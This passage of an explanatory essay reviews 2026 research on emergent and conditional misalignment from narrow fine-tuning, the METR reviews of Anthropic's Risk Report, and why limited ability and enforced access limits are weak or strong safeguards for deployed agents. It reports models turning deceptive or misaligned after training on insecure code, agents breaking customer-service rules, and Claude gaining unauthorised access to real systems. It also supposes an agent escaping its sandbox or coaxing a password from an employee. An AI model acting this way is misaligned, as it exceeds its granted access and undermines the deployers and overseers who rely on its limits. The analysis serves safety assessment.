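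*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) repeated the original experiment and attributes emergent misalignment to overtraining. Training GPT-4o on insecure code raised its rate of misaligned behaviour by 23 percentage points on a test of deception and by 13 points on a general test of alignment. The researchers also trained models from four other families, with between 4 billion and 671 billion parameters, and ran each experiment twice. Some models showed the effect in only one run, and an earlier study cited in the paper found no effect in one Qwen model. Narrow training can therefore cause emergent misalignment, but does not always do so.

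Training a model on a narrow task can worsen its conduct elsewhere, in ways that are partly predictable. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's internal activity before the narrow training gave some indication of which questions it would later answer badly. None of the alternative training schedules they tried taught the narrow task equally well while doing clearly less harm to the model's wider conduct.

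*Conditional misalignment* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that mixing good examples into the training data fixes misalignment. The researchers trained models on insecure code mixed with examples of helpful and harmless answers. The models looked well behaved on the standard questions, however much insecure code the mixture contained. But when the instructions mentioned coding, misaligned answers returned, and they became more common as the share of insecure code rose. The pattern held for GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1.

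A company that fine-tunes an agent therefore has to test its conduct both on its own job and outside it, because testing in only one setting could miss misconduct that appears only in the other. Waymo's school-bus defect was similar in one respect, since a change to how the cars predicted other traffic affected a situation its engineers had not been trying to change.

### Evidence that good conduct carries over

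The same tendency to generalise can spread good behaviour. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* reports that a few hundred examples of good answers were enough to restore a misaligned GPT-4o to normal, and the training evidently affected far more subjects than the examples covered. However, *Conditional misalignment* shows that a model can pass the standard tests and still misbehave in particular contexts, so a recovery measured only on those tests might be incomplete.

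Ordinary training provides older and broader evidence that good behaviour carries over. When OpenAI first used human feedback to train models to follow instructions, nearly all of the examples were in English and few concerned code. Ouyang and colleagues (2022) found that the models still followed instructions in other languages and answered questions about code, though less dependably. If good behaviour didn't carry over at all, a general assistant would need separate training for every subject its users might raise.

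Newer agents also follow rules better. In the customer-service tests by Rabanser and colleagues, where the rules include verifying a customer's identity and making no unauthorised changes, the most capable recent models broke the fewest rules. Most remaining violations were wrong charges or refunds, and few were severe. Developers may have trained their models on similar rules, so this is only moderate evidence that agents would also follow unfamiliar ones. Another AI model checked for violations and may have missed some.

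Developers can reasonably expect good conduct to carry over to most ordinary situations. They have much less evidence about rare or high-stakes ones, where a single lapse could do great harm.

### Low risk because of limited ability

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which covers its models up to July 15, rates the risk of a misaligned model causing a catastrophe as low, up from very low in its previous report.

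In October 2026, METR published an outside assessment by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or its training for good conduct. They thought Anthropic's report fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence, and they doubted that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

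The outside review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact it, but made no redactions. The review is still a serious qualification, because the reviewers agreed with the report's conclusion but doubted much of the argument for it.

A simple calculation shows why this kind of safety weakens as ability grows:

risk = P(attempt) × P(able to succeed) × P(safeguards fail)

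Suppose a model has a 1% chance of attempting something catastrophic, a 1% chance of being able to do it if it tries, and a 50% chance of getting past the safeguards if it tries and is able. The overall risk is 1 in 20,000. If the next model has a 50% chance of being able to do it and nothing else changes, the risk rises to 1 in 400. To bring the risk back to 1 in 20,000, the developer would need safeguards that stop 99% of the attempts the model could otherwise carry out.

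An agent's lack of ability is a poor safeguard because developers are working to make agents more capable. This safeguard can disappear without anyone's approval, and people may not notice. In June, METR couldn't establish an upper limit on the abilities of Claude Mythos 5 because it lacked hard enough tasks. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating AI research. A deployer who gave an agent broad access in October 2025 because it could hardly complete a freelance project would have lost much of that protection within 13 months without changing any permissions.

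An enforced limit stays in place when a more capable model takes over the same role. If the old model had no login to the payroll system, the new one has none either until somebody grants it. The deployer can test this limit by trying to open the payroll system from the agent's account, and most of that evidence still applies after the model changes. But a more capable agent might find a flaw in its sandbox or persuade an employee to share a password, so the deployer has to repeat the tests that depend on the agent's skill. The deployer also has to confirm that the limit exists. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four tests in which Claude gained unauthorised access to real systems after a configuration error connected it to the internet, which its instructions said it couldn't reach.
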